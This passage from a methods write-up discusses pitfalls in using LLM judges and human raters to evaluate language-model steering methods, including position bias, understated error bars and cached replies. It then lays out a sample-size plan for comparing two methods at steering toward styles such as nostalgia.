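When the judges chose the better of two answers instead of scoring each one, their preferences for particular systems had almost no effect on the results. However, the same system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. This supports ranking steering methods by paired comparisons, with each pair judged in both orders, although Anand tested ordinary language models, not steered ones.

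The wording of the judge's prompt also adds variation. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that standard errors that ignored the choice of judge and prompt were 53% to 70% too small in two applications, so the confidence intervals should have been two to three times as wide. Collecting more data made the problem worse, because the intervals narrowed around an estimate that still depended on one judge and one prompt.

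Few papers provide enough information to check for these problems. In an audit of 628 papers, Anand found that fewer than one in four stated whether the evaluation had been run more than once. Even repeated runs can mislead if the service that provides the judges stores its earlier replies and returns them again. At first, this made 99.8% of the repeated judgements in this study exact copies. A researcher who missed this would have concluded that the judges were perfectly consistent.

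A null test can catch some of these errors. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* compares two samples from the same model, so the true difference is zero. A steering researcher could do the same with two sets of outputs from method A. If the difference between them is often significant, the intervals are too narrow.

### A plan for comparing A and B

Suppose the researcher wants to claim that B is better than A at steering towards abstract styles in general, with nostalgia as one of them. A study of this size would be enough to detect a true win rate of 60%:

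| Part of the study | Number |
|---|---|
| Targets | 60, drawn at random from a longer list of styles and moods |
| Instructions for choosing the strength | 5 per target |
| Fresh instructions for the test | 10 per target |
| Training runs | 2 per method and target, each used for half the test instructions |
| Pairs of outputs | 600, one per test instruction |
| Raters | 60, each judging 30 pairs from 30 different targets |
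| Judgements | 1,800, three per pair |

Raters see the two texts in each pair in random order, and half the questions ask which text shows less of the target. The majority decides each pair, and a tie counts as half a win. If verdicts on the same target have a correlation of 0.2, the 600 verdicts give about as much information as 214 independent ones, slightly more than the required 194. B would have to win about 57% of the pairs for the 95% interval to exclude 50%.

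A second group of raters scores all 1,200 answers for usefulness and readability on the kettle rubric's 0-to-2 scale. Before anyone sees the results, the researcher decides how much loss is acceptable, for example 0.2 points. If the difference between the two answers to an instruction has a standard deviation of 0.8 and the same correlation within targets, the margin of error will be about 0.11 points, which is small enough to check this limit.

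The researcher can say that B steers better than A if the interval for B's win rate, computed by resampling targets, lies entirely above 50%, and the intervals for usefulness and readability both exclude a loss of more than 0.2 points. A win rate of 64% with an interval from 58% to 70% would meet the first condition. If B also scored 0.35 points lower on usefulness, as its vague instructions for descaling the kettle suggest it might, the researcher could instead say that B expresses the targets more strongly but gives less useful answers. An interval for the win rate from 44% to 57% would not show which method is better, and it would be too wide to show that they are equally good.

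A developer who only needs nostalgia can replace the 60 targets with about 200 different instructions, comparing one pair of outputs for each and spreading them over several training runs of both methods. The developer will need more instructions if outputs from the same run tend to win or lose together. The result would support choosing B for nostalgia, but not for sarcasm.
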